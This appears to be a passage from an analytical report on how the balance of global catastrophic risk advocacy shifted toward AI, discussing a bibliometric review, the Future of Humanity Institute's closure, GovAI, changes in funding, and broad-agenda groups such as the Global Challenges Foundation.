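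The review's search terms and database also lead it to understate the amount of research on nuclear war and AI safety. Nuclear war has no cluster, partly because, according to Jehn and colleagues, scholars had studied it for decades before anyone used the term "global catastrophic risk". Much technical research on AI safety appears on internet forums that OpenAlex does not index.

The review cannot show whether recommendations have moved toward AI, because it counts research documents, not recommendations. A philosophical paper that gives governments no advice counts as one document, and so would the Cambridge centre's 2019 report, with its 59 policy options, if the search found it. The data also end in July 2024, before California and New York passed their laws on AI developers and before the campaign to ban superintelligence reached a wide audience.

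In a study that Jehn and colleagues cite, the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched the United Nations digital library for mentions of existential hazards and found that 69% concerned nuclear war. If the field seems preoccupied with AI, this is partly because governments and older institutions had long focused on nuclear war.

### Money, closures and new organisations

Organisations can change the balance of advice by opening, closing or running out of money. The best-known closure is the Future of Humanity Institute, which had tilted toward AI long before it closed in 2024. Its *Annual Review 2016* lists four core areas: technical AI safety, AI strategy, biotechnology safety and "macrostrategy", the study of how present actions might affect humanity's long-term future.

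AI governance research survived the closure better than the institute's broader work because it already had its own organisation, GovAI. GovAI grew out of the institute's work on AI, became independent in 2021 and was never meant to cover every hazard. It was founded on the belief that AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In 2025, a record 74 people took part in its three-month fellowship, and former participants went on to employers including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute. The fellowship also affects later advice, since its graduates will include both writers of recommendations and officials who receive them.

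Nuclear policy lost a major funder when the MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy, stopped making grants on nuclear issues. Some of its last nuclear grants paid for the network behind the European Leadership Network's handbook. When such a funder leaves, AI's share of the advice can rise even if AI groups receive no extra money.

Some donors still funded work beyond AI. Founders Pledge helped launch Global Shield, which works on every kind of catastrophe. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began looking for a wider range of funders in 2025, and its *Annual Report 2025* describes programmes on AI, neurotechnology, biotechnology and climate interventions. These examples don't show how much money went to broader work compared with AI, which would require grant totals by hazard for several years.

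### Groups that still work on many risks

The Global Challenges Foundation gives AI less prominence than the other groups do. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* had a chapter on AI in general, but *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* covers AI only in military decisions. The 2026 report's other topics are climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction and asteroids. It no longer has chapters on pandemics or supervolcanoes, so the list of risks has become shorter without moving toward AI.

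The foundation's own advice is mostly about international institutions. In *A system under stress*, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape (2026) want governments to deal with connected risks together, strengthen international law and give poorer countries more say. They point out that countries coordinate a response when an asteroid has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, but have no comparable arrangement for the collapse of a major Atlantic current, which they consider much more likely.

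Mineur and colleagues also describe what the foundation's partners are asking for. A United Nations commissioner for future generations would be a routine institutional reform. Making ecocide, the severe destruction of the natural world, an international crime and adopting a treaty on autonomous weapons would both be restrictive regulation. The foundation also supports reform of the United Nations Charter, and any such reform would need to be judged on its content. The foundation has been interested in stronger world institutions since at least 2015, when it wanted a new international body with power to make decisions.

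Other groups have kept a broad agenda too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded by scientists who built the first atomic bombs, still lists nuclear risk, climate change, biological threats and disruptive technologies as its main subjects in its *2025 Annual Report*. GCRI's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* argues that governments miss useful opportunities when they deal with one risk at a time. A food reserve, for instance, could help after a nuclear war or a supervolcanic eruption.

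Kinninmont and colleagues cover nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and disruptive technologies such as AI. They begin with the commitments governments have already made, including the Paris Agreement on climate change, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. They find that only AI and other new technologies lack a binding global treaty.

AI may be prominent partly because its campaigners have more to propose. Campaigners on older dangers can ask governments to keep, fund or strengthen existing agreements, while those working on AI have to propose the agreements, the regulators and often the definitions. An AI group could therefore produce many more new proposals than a nuclear group of the same size, even if both thought their subjects equally urgent. New proposals are also more newsworthy than requests to fund decades-old agreements.

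### Did the old groups change, or did new ones join?

AI may have become more prominent because existing organisations changed their agendas, because new AI-only groups joined the field, or because AI work drew more attention than before. All three could be true at once, but a critic who thinks the field abandoned nuclear war and pandemics is right only if the first explains most of the change.

The Future of Life Institute fits the first explanation well, and the Simon Institute probably does too. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was already working on AI in 2021, and the Global Challenges Foundation moved slightly away from it. Four organisations are too few to represent the field, but they are enough to show that the shift toward AI was not uniform.

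New groups can raise AI's share of recommendations without any existing group changing its position. Suppose ten organisations each make ten recommendations, three of them about AI, so that AI accounts for 30%. If five AI-only groups then join and make ten each, AI accounts for 80 of 150, or 53%. Something similar happened after 2020, when the Center for AI Safety, ControlAI and AI Safety Connect joined the debate with AI as their subject. Between them, they helped promote SB 1047, the campaign to ban superintelligence and the 2026 appeal on self-improving AI.

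The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a better example of growing attention. It has worked on AI since 2000, so its draft treaty does not reflect a recent change of subject. Magazines and legislators only later became interested in its views.

The Future of Life Institute's letters also suggest that AI attracts more attention than other risks. Its 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development had more than 30,000 signatures within six months. In 2024, it launched a letter with The Elders about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, which attracted nearly 4,000. The comparison is rough because the two letters may have had different publicity and rules for signing. The 2023 letter is the institute's best known, but the institute was still asking governments to act on the other three dangers a year later.

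New groups and greater attention probably explain more of the change than most older organisations switching to AI would. Testing this would require a dated list of each organisation's recommendations, including unreported ones, and a consistent rule for what counts as an AI proposal.
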